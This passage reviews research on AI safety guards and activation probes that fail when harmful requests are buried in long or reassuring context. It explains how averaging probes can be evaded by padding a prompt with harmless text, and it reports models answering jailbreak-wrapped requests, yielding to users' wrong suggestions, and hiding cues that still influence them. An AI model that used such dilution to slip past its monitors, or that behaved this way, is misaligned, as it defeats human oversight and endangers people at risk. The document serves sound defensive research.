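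That guard, kNNGuard, compares a language model's internal state at the end of a prompt with its states for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. Ronchetti measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, which random guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. kNNGuard did so 74 per cent of the time for short prompts and 55 per cent for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. A simpler component that processed only the first 256 tokens scored 76 to 81 per cent on the long prompts.

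The main cause was that all the examples were short, and the model's internal states change with length regardless of content. Comparing long prompts against longer examples raised the figure from 55 to 72 per cent, and scoring the prompt every 256 tokens raised it to 83 per cent. A guard trained on short texts could have a similar weakness, which would explain some of the loss that Chen and colleagues attribute to length.

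### Harmless documents from a search

A guard's verdict can also change with much less added text. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models with guard instructions. The study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions.

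On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9 per cent of the questions, ranging from about 3 per cent for the most stable guard to 24 per cent for Llama Guard 4. Every question was harmful, so the 72 per cent of changes that went to "safe" were errors, and the rest corrected earlier mistakes. When the guards judged replies instead, 8.4 per cent of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64 per cent were for the worse.

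They also tested 1,569 harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous. About 14 per cent of the verdicts changed, but most of these changes corrected false alarms and only a third were errors. The documents pushed the guards towards "safe" on both kinds of question, so the guards missed more harm but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers call this a benign-context bias, and suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content.

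One document changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did. Dilution should grow with the amount of text, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. But in two of the guards, the number of documents did affect the direction of the changes. On harmful questions, the share of Llama Guard 4's changes that were towards "safe" rose from 55 per cent with one document to 95 per cent with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50 to 75 per cent. A single document seems to have changed borderline verdicts in both directions, while further documents shifted them mostly towards "safe", as dilution would.

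She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. More reasoning reduced the share of changed verdicts by only 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for replies in the one model they could test. Telling the guards to ignore the documents made changes rarer in several of them, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were errors. A developer who knows which part of the prompt came from the search can avoid the problem by sending the guard only the user's question. The documents would then need a separate check, since a search can also return harmful text.

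## Activation probes and the arithmetic of averaging

Researchers have to infer from attention measurements how harmless text hides an unsafe passage from a guard model. For some activation probes, the cause is clear from the formula. These probes average a score over every token, so harmless tokens with low scores bring the average down.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model. Gemini computes these states anyway when it processes a prompt, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a separate language model. But probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on long ones.

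### How the average falls

The simplest design is a mean-pooled linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in a token's internal state, x, by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token, written w·x. The score for the whole prompt is the mean over its n tokens:

prompt score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n

The probe flags a prompt if the average score of its tokens is above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0, a harmful request has ten tokens that score +6 each, and every harmless token scores −1. With 20 harmless tokens, the average is (60 − 20) ÷ 30 = +1.33, and the probe flags the prompt. With 990 harmless tokens, the average is (60 − 990) ÷ 1,000 = −0.93, and the probe does not flag it, although the harmful request is unchanged.

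Adding the scores instead of averaging them would give totals of +40 and −930, and so the same two verdicts. The underlying problem is that the probe scores each harmless token −1, which counts it as slight evidence of safety, and 990 of these outweigh ten strong signs of danger. In Bayes' theorem, an irrelevant detail adds zero to the log odds. If harmless tokens scored exactly 0, the total would stay at 60 and the average could never fall below the threshold.

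Training on short prompts encourages the negative scores. A harmless training prompt contains only harmless tokens, so its average score falls below the threshold only if most of those tokens score below it.

### Requests among a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and chose the thresholds using short prompts. For the long test prompts, they had Gemini reproduce public code repositories related to a coding request and placed them before or after the request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million. The researchers built the long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

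The table shows how often each classifier missed an attack or wrongly flagged ordinary harmless traffic.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
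| Attention probe, switched to maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Window probe (the researchers' choice) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, so this is not a paired test, but that difference could hardly explain a rise in the averaging probe's miss rate from 13.7 to 99.1 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with the probe catching two of 231 long attacks.

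The second row is better evidence that averaging is to blame. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe in the same way as the one above it and changed only how it combines the token scores in use. It keeps a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token, and takes the highest value that this average reaches. It missed only four of the 231 long attacks. The harmful tokens must therefore still have stood out among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and the overall average hid them. (The researchers kept the best of 100 training runs for each design, so the two probes may not have identical weights.)

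An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns to compute a weight for each token, using the same softmax function as attention in a language model, so it can give suspicious tokens more influence. However, enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If each harmful token in the earlier example gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the weighted average with 990 harmless tokens is +2.5 instead of −0.93. But it falls below zero once there are more than 6,000 harmless tokens, and with 900,000 it is −0.99.

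The measured rates agree with this calculation better than with the paper's description. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much in long contexts, but in their results the probes raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed 87.9 per cent of long attacks.

### Lowering the threshold

As harmless text is added, the average falls towards the harmless text's own average score, which is −1 in the example, but always stays above it. A threshold just above −1 would therefore seem to solve the problem.

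However, the gap soon becomes too small to use as prompts get longer. It is 0.07 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 0.00008 in one of 900,000. A threshold could work with a gap that small only if every harmless document had almost exactly the same average score, which is unlikely for documents as different as a novel and a code repository.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of changing the threshold. Its average harm score fell as the researchers added harmless sentences, then levelled off near 0. They reset the threshold to −18, chosen to flag 1 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, and the detector flagged every prompt they tested with up to 256 added sentences. But the score levelled off at the average for the added sentences alone, which is far above −18. The detector should therefore flag those sentences even without a harmful request,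 so its success may be weak evidence that it can detect one.

Their other remedy weights each token by how harmful it looks, so low-scoring sentences have almost no influence. The prompt's score then stayed the same no matter how many of the 256 sentences they added, and false alarms on the same harmless prompts did not increase. This weighting is close to taking the maximum, because only the most suspicious tokens affect the score much.

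### The price of taking the maximum

A probe that takes the maximum uses only the highest token score. In the example this is +6 with 20 harmless tokens and still +6 with 990, so the added harmless text doesn't lower the probe's score. MultiMax, the version by Kramár and colleagues, scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score from each way, and adds these maxima.

The disadvantage is more false alarms, as with chunked checking, and a long prompt has far more tokens than chunks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless tokens is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance for a single token. If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which may be acceptable, but 99.99 per cent for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

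The attention probe shows both sides of this trade-off. When the researchers switched it from a weighted average to the maximum, it caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44.0 per cent of long harmless prompts, up from none. It wrongly flagged only 1.9 per cent of short harmless prompts. The long and short harmless prompts came from the same collection of coding requests, so comparing them is closer to a paired test than comparing the long and short attacks.

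The false alarms are evidently not independent across tokens. If they were, a 44 per cent rate at 900,000 tokens would mean a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million per token, and only 0.06 per cent of 1,000-token prompts would set off the alarm. The real rate on short prompts was about 30 times higher. False alarms must be concentrated in certain prompts, perhaps those on subjects close to hacking, so the rate rises more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

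A false alarm rate this high also makes the perfect detection rate less impressive, because the long attacks contain code from related repositories, and some of that code may have set off the alarm by itself. The concern is greater for a MultiMax probe that scored tokens in 20 ways, which missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1 per cent of long harmless prompts. A version that scored tokens in 10 ways flagged 7.8 per cent of those prompts. Each extra score adds another maximum that an odd token can raise, but results for these designs varied so much between training runs that the number of scores may not fully explain the difference.

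### Averaging over short windows

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two methods by averaging the scores within every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then taking the highest of these averages. If one harmless token scores +6 and the nine around it score −1, a plain average gives that window (6 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.3, which doesn't set off the alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score +6 still average +6, however long the prompt is. The actual probe uses weighted averages, which would suppress a single high-scoring token less reliably.

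This probe missed 3.0 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts. It also had a lower overall error rate than the averaging probes and the purely maximum-based probes. That rate combines all the tests and gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

The low miss rate depends partly on that choice of weights. Kramár and colleagues also report results with missed attacks given a fifth of the weight, which favours higher thresholds. The same design then missed 10.0 per cent of long attacks and flagged 0.4 per cent of long harmless prompts. The mean-pooled probe still failed, missing every long attack.

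A window of ten tokens suits a request that appears in one place. The selected probe missed 26.3 per cent of attacks in which a conversation became harmful gradually over several messages, about three times its miss rate for short attacks. Those conversations differ from single requests in other ways, and the training data included only 41 of them, so the window may not be the main cause. But like chunked checking, the probe can't combine clues from different messages, unless the language model has already connected them in its internal states.

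### Training on long prompts

When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and false alarms on long harmless prompts rose only to 1.2 per cent. An attention probe can evidently learn to ignore a million tokens of code if its training includes long prompts.

Training on long prompts took 22 times the computing resources. A probe learns from the internal states at every token, and the states for many prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips. The researchers had to keep moving data in and out, which also rules out the quick experiments that make probes attractive. The window probe came within a few missed attacks of the same result without any long training prompts. Because the test set was so small, that difference is weak evidence about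 which probe is better.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The final design uses the highest and lowest values across the prompt, which is a form of maximum pooling, although the search had no instruction to use it. It missed 4.8 per cent of long attacks. The probe's weights were trained only on short prompts, but the search used results on some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. The paper's description of the design as one that copes with long prompts after training only on short ones is therefore true only of the weights.

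### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade can reduce errors with less compute by having a language model check only the prompts that are hard for the probe to classify. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to the language model.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts Flash had to check as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another.

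A cascade helps only if the probe gives uncertain scores to the prompts it would otherwise misclassify. In the worked example, a harmful request among 900,000 harmless tokens has an average score of almost exactly −1, just like a harmless prompt. An averaging probe would clear it without passing it to the language model. Long prompts can also be harder for the language model to classify. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.4 per cent of short attacks and 55.4 per cent of long ones.

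Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but they don't name the design Google chose. They also say that deliberate evasion remains a problem. The selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and Flash missed 20.7 per cent. A better way of combining scores can't help much when the probe no longer scores the individual tokens as harmful.

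Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar cascade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe scores each reply continuously as Claude writes it, and a high score at any point counts, so in effect the probe takes the maximum score over the reply. To prevent one odd token from triggering an alarm, the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens during training and used a moving average in operation.

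They also changed how the probe learns from its examples. Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may begin the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent for that shared opening. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty. The method also heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is important for a probe whose verdict depends on its highest score.

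In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the probe's alarms led to no refusal. A cascade like this can work with a probe that raises many false alarms, although very long conversations would presumably make up a growing share of what the larger classifier checks. Anthropic's comparison of probe designs used conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth the length of Google's long prompts.

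### Later work on combining scores

Other studies from 2026 confirm that averaging can hide a signal in much shorter texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared probes on texts of at most 512 tokens by measuring the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. That chance was 0.85 with the mean over all tokens and 0.88 with the maximum. Averaging over only the reply raised it to 0.93, so the prompt tokens had evidently been diluting the signal. Using only the last token gave the highest value, 0.95.

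Probing the last token works well because the language model has already combined information from the whole text there. But the probe then depends on the model's attention, which can also be diluted in a long text.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect invented facts in a model's answers. The advantage of the maximum over the mean grew with answer length. For one model, it rose from 8.1 points for answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. False statements are probably confined to a few places in a long answer, as a harmful request is in a long prompt.

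Learned weights don't reliably solve the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes did consistently worse than plain averaging when unsafe examples were rare in the training data, and on one dataset the gap was largest for long replies. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and a few unsafe examples may not be enough for both. Balancing the training data reduced the gap on long replies but didn't close it.

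Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) addresses a related training problem. A method that concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens may lead the probe to settle on the wrong words early on, when the scores are mostly noise. SingProbe therefore starts by averaging over all tokens and gives more weight to the riskiest ones only once their scores clearly differ from the rest. Ant Group released versions for 29 open models that slow them down by less than 0.5 per cent. It also published a benchmark that measures whether a probe stays silent during the harmless opening of a reply and reacts promptly when unsafe content appears, which an ordinary test with one verdict per reply can't measure.

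In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to reduce the false alarms of maximum-based probes. They argue that such probes react to isolated technical terms, so a biologist's ordinary question can look like a request for a weapon. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of relying mostly on the highest one. They also train it with a penalty for giving uneven scores to the suspicious parts of harmless conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless conversations, it caught about 36 per cent more of the harmful ones than earlier probes of this type.

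The eight high-scoring windows may not be independent, because each window starts one token after the previous one. A single alarming word appears in 16 windows and can produce all eight high scores. The required number also stays at eight however long the conversation is, so a long harmless conversation has more chances to reach it than a short one.

He and colleagues compared their probe with Google's window design, and theirs did better in their tests on chemical weapons. But their conversations on biological and chemical subjects averaged only about 3,000 tokens, and conversations that short barely test the main advantage of Google's design. They report that their probe still performs worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, particularly long ones with many messages, where a sustained, legitimate discussion can produce the same steady high scores as planning an attack.

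## Training safeguards to respond to the risk itself

Developers can work around a safeguard that harmless text misleads by checking a document in chunks or changing how a probe combines its scores. They can also try to train the safeguard not to be misled. This requires training data in which only the risk predicts the right response, and ordinary safety data is rarely like that.

### How a safeguard learns a shortcut

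A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Suppose a developer trains a crisis classifier on real messages. Among messages with lab results, 5 per cent come from someone in danger, against 30 per cent of those without. Blood tests don't protect anyone. The rates differ because most people who paste in lab results want to know about their cholesterol. If the classifier adds up evidence as log odds, the presence of lab results is worth

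ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) − ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −2.94 + 0.85 ≈ −2.1

A lab table in a message divides the odds of danger by about eight. If the odds based on the rest of the message are 4 to 1 (80 per cent), the table reduces them to about 0.5 to 1 (33 per cent), so an alert with a threshold of 50 per cent would not trigger.

The inference is correct for a randomly chosen message from the training data. It fails when the person has already written about an overdose, because the lab table then adds almost no information. An ideal learner would therefore give the table a weight near zero. Real classifiers may still give it some weight, since a table is easy to detect and people describe suicidal thoughts in many different ways. Relying on the table would do the most harm in a health product, where many people in danger will also have lab results.

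Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately created a shortcut in a language model. They trained it on 256 harmful requests, each with a reply explaining what was wrong with the request. For the roughly 51 requests that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot", the reply also opened with a stock refusal. The model then answered 72 per cent of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as questions about taking photographs, compared with 88 per cent when it was trained without stock refusals.

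They repeated this with four other words, and each time the model answered fewer questions containing the chosen word. The falls ranged from 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest, for "money", is misleading, because answers to those questions fell by 18 points even when the stock refusals were paired with a different word. With only 50 questions per word, a 6-point fall is just three questions. Still, answers fell for all five words, and about 50 examples were enough to produce these results. These shortcuts made the model refuse harmless questions, whereas a shortcut based on lab results would make a safeguard miss real danger.

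### A balanced set of examples

A developer can remove the correlation by collecting examples for all four combinations of risk and reassurance.

| | With normal lab results | Without lab results |
|---|---|---|
| Risk present | Thoughts of an overdose: alert | Thoughts of an overdose: alert |
| Risk absent | Question about vitamins: no alert | Question about vitamins: no alert |

With 500 messages in each cell, half the messages are risky whether or not they include lab results, so lab results don't change the log odds that a message is risky. The cells don't have to be equal, as long as the share of risky messages is the same with and without lab results. But equal cells make risky messages far more common in the training data than in practice. If one real message in 1,000 is risky, the developer has to subtract about 6.9 from the classifier's log odds after training, or the classifier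 will raise far too many alerts.

Writing every scenario in all four versions keeps the surrounding details the same. But the necessary differences between the risky and harmless versions can create new shortcuts. For example, the writers might end more of the harmless messages with a question mark. The final token similarly influenced some measurements of the harmfulness direction inside language models.

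Such accidents are likely to be smaller when there are more distinct scenarios. If a feature appears in about half of N risky and N harmless messages, the chance log-odds shift has a standard error of about √(8 ÷ N). With 50 scenarios this is 0.4, so a few features in every hundred will change the odds by a factor of more than two. With 800 it is 0.1, and few features will change the odds by more than about a fifth. Rewording the 50 scenarios sixteen times also produces 800 messages, but it helps much less because the rewordings repeat many of the same accidents.

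Balancing lab results in the training set does not address other irrelevant additions. Also varying a relative's remark and some filler requires 16 versions of each scenario, and the developer has to think of each addition in advance.

### Giving the same answer with and without the addition

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt the same way when irrelevant text is added to it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two forms of it at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both start with a clean prompt that the model handles well and a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue.

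The output-level form records the model's own answer to the clean prompt, y, and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped one:

loss = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

Nobody has to write the answers, and a developer who changes the model's rules can generate new ones. The activation-level form works on the model's internal states, h, and penalises the distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

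Here h₀ is the state in the original model, and the average covers all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied the clean prompt's states into a small Gemma model as it processed the wrapped prompt. The model resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent.

The first full test also used wrong suggestions. The user said they favoured an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, which is fairly similar to the brother saying he thinks the alarm is nothing. Gemma 2 27B resisted the suggestion 70.4 per cent of the time before training, 80.0 per cent after output-level training and 82.4 per cent after activation-level training. Neither method made it do worse on questions without a suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0 per cent and gained at most 3.2 percentage points.

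The second test used harmful requests surrounded by manipulative text, such as role play or a long list of harmless requests. The training set contained between 830 and 1,330 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered it when it was surrounded by manipulative text. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two test sets of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

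| Training | Harmful answered, ClearHarm | Harmful answered, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Output-level training nearly eliminated harmful answers on one set, but the model began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Every training example was a harmful request that ended in a refusal, so the wrapping itself predicted refusal. The model probably refused the WildJailbreak requests because they have similar wrapping. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would fix the problem. They chose settings by a score that balanced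 safety and helpfulness, and some other settings improved safety less but caused fewer false refusals.

The two forms of training seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training pushed the internal states for the two prompts further apart, while activation-level training barely changed how likely the model was to give the target answer. Combining them in Gemini gave about the same results as output-level training alone.

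Consistency training also preserves whatever the model did with the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only cases that the model had originally handled well. Consistency training would not fix the four suicide scenarios in which ChatGPT Health never showed its crisis banner. In the antidepressant scenario, where adding objective data made the banner more frequent, training the model to respond as it did without the data would make the product worse by showing the banner less often.

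### Matching only the safety behaviour

Training a model to give the same answer with or without the added context also causes problems when that context deserves a reply. Someone who mentions an overdose and also asks about a blood test should get help with both, but a model trained this way would learn not to discuss the blood test.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, instead match only how often one chosen behaviour occurs. The model answers each version of a prompt many times. If p is the rate of the behaviour with the addition and p₀ the rate without it, each answer to the prompt with the addition earns

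reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Say the behaviour is recommending a helpline, and the model does so in 90 per cent of answers without lab results and 50 per cent with them. An answer that includes the helpline earns −(0.5 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2, and one that leaves it out earns −0.2. The rewards fall to zero when the rates match, and the model remains free to explain the blood test however it likes. The reference can also combine several versions of the prompt, so a developer could choose the version with the highest rate of warnings. For the antidepressant scenario, that would be the version with data.

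The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions, not on warnings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on that cue and five unfamiliar ones. Output-level consistency training worked better than rate matching on the familiar cue. On the unfamiliar cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but in GPT-OSS only rate matching reduced the model's average susceptibility. Output-level training did not, mainly because it made the model more susceptible to the only cue spread over several turns of conversation.

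Output-level training also taught both models to stop mentioning cues that still influenced them, which Imran and colleagues call obfuscation. Obfuscation would make errors like those of ChatGPT Health harder to diagnose, since the tool's remark that normal potassium was "reassuring" is one of the few signs of how it reached its advice. Rate matching largely avoided this problem, although GPT-OSS mentioned the familiar cue less often.

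Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, whereas the output-level method needed at least 2,000. But the model had to answer both versions of each question 128 times, giving more than 16,000 answers, so the method saves work on writing scenarios but doesn't save computation. That could be worthwhile for rare and sensitive cases such as suicidal messages, but with only 64 scenarios, the model could easily learn accidental shortcuts.

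### Pairs that differ in the risk

Consistency training teaches a model which details should not change its answer. To teach it which details should, developers can use contrastive pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to train Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics.

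The model was first trained on refusals alone, using about 40,000 harmful political prompts. Refusals of such prompts rose from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent, and unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2 per cent, a change that tests of harmful requests alone would have missed.

A language model then rewrote harmful training prompts into pairs of a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart. In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to the training data and tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs. Training rewarded refusals on the harmful examples and kept the model's predictions on the harmless ones close to those of the original model, which limited how far refusals could spread to harmless prompts.

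| Refused in the new pairs | Without harmless counterparts | With harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, this trade-off is worthwhile as long as missing a harmful request is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may be true for political persuasion, but it is unlikely to be true for a message about an overdose.

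Many training methods have the model write its own refusals and discard the prompts it fails to refuse. With a single attempt per prompt, this would have removed 20 per cent of the harmful prompts, probably including many of the hardest. Giving the model up to four rounds of increasingly firm instructions reduced the loss to 0.2 per cent. A developer who collected warnings with only one attempt per message would probably discard the messages in which reassuring details had suppressed the warning.

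The evidence covers one topic and mainly one model, and the same procedure generated the training and test pairs. The pairs vary only the request, not the amount of reassurance around it. A developer could combine the two approaches by making a second version of each pair, with the same lab results added to both the harmful and the harmless request. Together, the two versions would fill all four cells of the balanced table.

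### Reasons in place of stock refusals

A reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" fits any harmful request, so a model can learn to give it whenever a few alarming words appear, but an explanation of the danger has to mention what the person asked. Kim and Kim therefore removed the stock refusal from their 256 safety examples and kept only the explanation. They mixed these examples with 1,024 ordinary instructions and used them to train four base models that had no earlier safety training.

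The table shows how often two of the models answered. In the last row, the explanations name the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, instead of calling it "this kind of behaviour".

| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless questions (two sets) | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests (two sets) | Mistral-7B, harmless questions (two sets) | Mistral-7B, harmful requests (two sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
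| Refusal and reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% | 49%, 55% | 1%, 0% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% | 75%, 77% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason naming the action | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% | 83%, 85% | 6%, 8% |

The models wrongly refused far fewer harmless questions but answered a few more harmful requests. To investigate why, the researchers removed words from 79 harmless questions and measured which removals most affected the Llama model's first token. The most influential words were meaningful ones in 78 questions after training on reasons alone, but in only 7 after training that included stock refusals. In 48 questions, the most influential word after training with stock refusals was an isolated risky one.

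Repeating the same opening seems to matter as much as what the opening says. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44 per cent of the first set of harmless questions, down from 71. With fifteen varied refusals, it answered 55 per cent, more than with one repeated refusal. A model that learns a fixed opening for risky requests can select it before processing much of the request's meaning, which fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response.

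These results concern false refusals, where alarming words appear in a harmless question. Kim and Kim did not add reassuring material to a dangerous message, so they don't show that training on reasons would preserve a warning. Attention to meaningful words could even suppress the warning, since "normal" is a meaningful word in a lab report. The closest evidence comes from four sets of harmful requests with manipulative phrasing. On these, removing the stock refusal lowered the average rate of harmful answers by only one percentage point in each model, from 21 to 20 per cent in one and from 16 to 15 per cent in the other.

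### Long examples of safe behaviour

Safety training examples are usually short, so a model may never have had to apply its training in a long document. To fill this gap, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built LongSafety, a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Some examples put a harmful question after harmless documents, others hide harmful information in a harmless text, and the rest use text that is harmful throughout. Lu and colleagues later gave the same name to a separate benchmark.

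The researchers trained six open models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The four options were typically to misunderstand the task, fail to find the relevant information, recognise the danger but respond unsafely, or respond safely. The share of safe choices rose in every model, for example from 43.2 to 50.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.4 to 66.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

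In a control experiment to test whether the length of the examples mattered, the researchers kept the same questions and answers but removed the long contexts, then added general training on long texts. This produced gains of about 7 points in Llama and 8 in Qwen, compared with 11 and 12 when the safety examples kept their long contexts. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any long safety examples. The long contexts added 4 to 5 points, a much smaller effect than for the activation probe that missed most long attacks until its training included long prompts.

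The gains were also smallest where harmful information formed part of a longer text, the category most like the email that mentions a carbon monoxide alarm. The six models improved by an average of only 2 points there, and Llama-3.2-3B got 9 points worse. The six models improved by about 11 points when the context was harmless and the question caused the problem.

Models trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens also did better at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and on unfamiliar tasks. The test did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to choose cautious options. Choosing a safe answer from a list also doesn't show that a model would give a warning unprompted, in its own words.

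### Refusals that can start later

Reassuring context might change only the opening of an answer, in which case a model that has also learned to stop partway through can still refuse. Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin by complying and turn into a refusal at a random point. They also proposed protecting existing refusals by limiting how far later training can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens.

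Such training could use the harm signal that sometimes returns while a model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that this signal, read at an inserted marker, becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. But this does not show that a model recovers after reassuring context has caused it to begin such an answer.

Irpan and colleagues suggest combining this idea with consistency training, though they had not tried it. The developer would take the model's bad answer to the wrapped prompt, cut it at a random point and train the model to continue with its good answer to the clean prompt.

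A warning loses less of its value than a refusal does when it comes late in a reply. A reply can explain a blood test for three sentences and then give a helpline number, so its opening words don't determine whether the person gets help. Training examples that start with the test results and end with the warning would directly teach a model to add a warning after it has begun answering.

### Context that should change the answer

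All these methods depend on someone knowing which additions are irrelevant, but some context should change the answer. Objective data, for example, made ChatGPT Health much better at recognising patients who could safely stay at home. If the tool were trained to give the same advice with the data as without it, it would again send nearly all of these patients to a doctor. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests were not exhaustive.

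Developers can use the likelihood ratio to decide whether a safeguard should ignore an added detail. For each detail, they name the specific danger and estimate the ratio, given the rest of the message. In the carbon monoxide example, the safeguard should ignore the clean water test and use the single chirp. People who know the danger should make these judgements before they see what the model does. A separate group could rate the details first, as in Tetlock and Boettger's study. If experts disagree about a detail, training the model to ignore it would treat an open question as settled.

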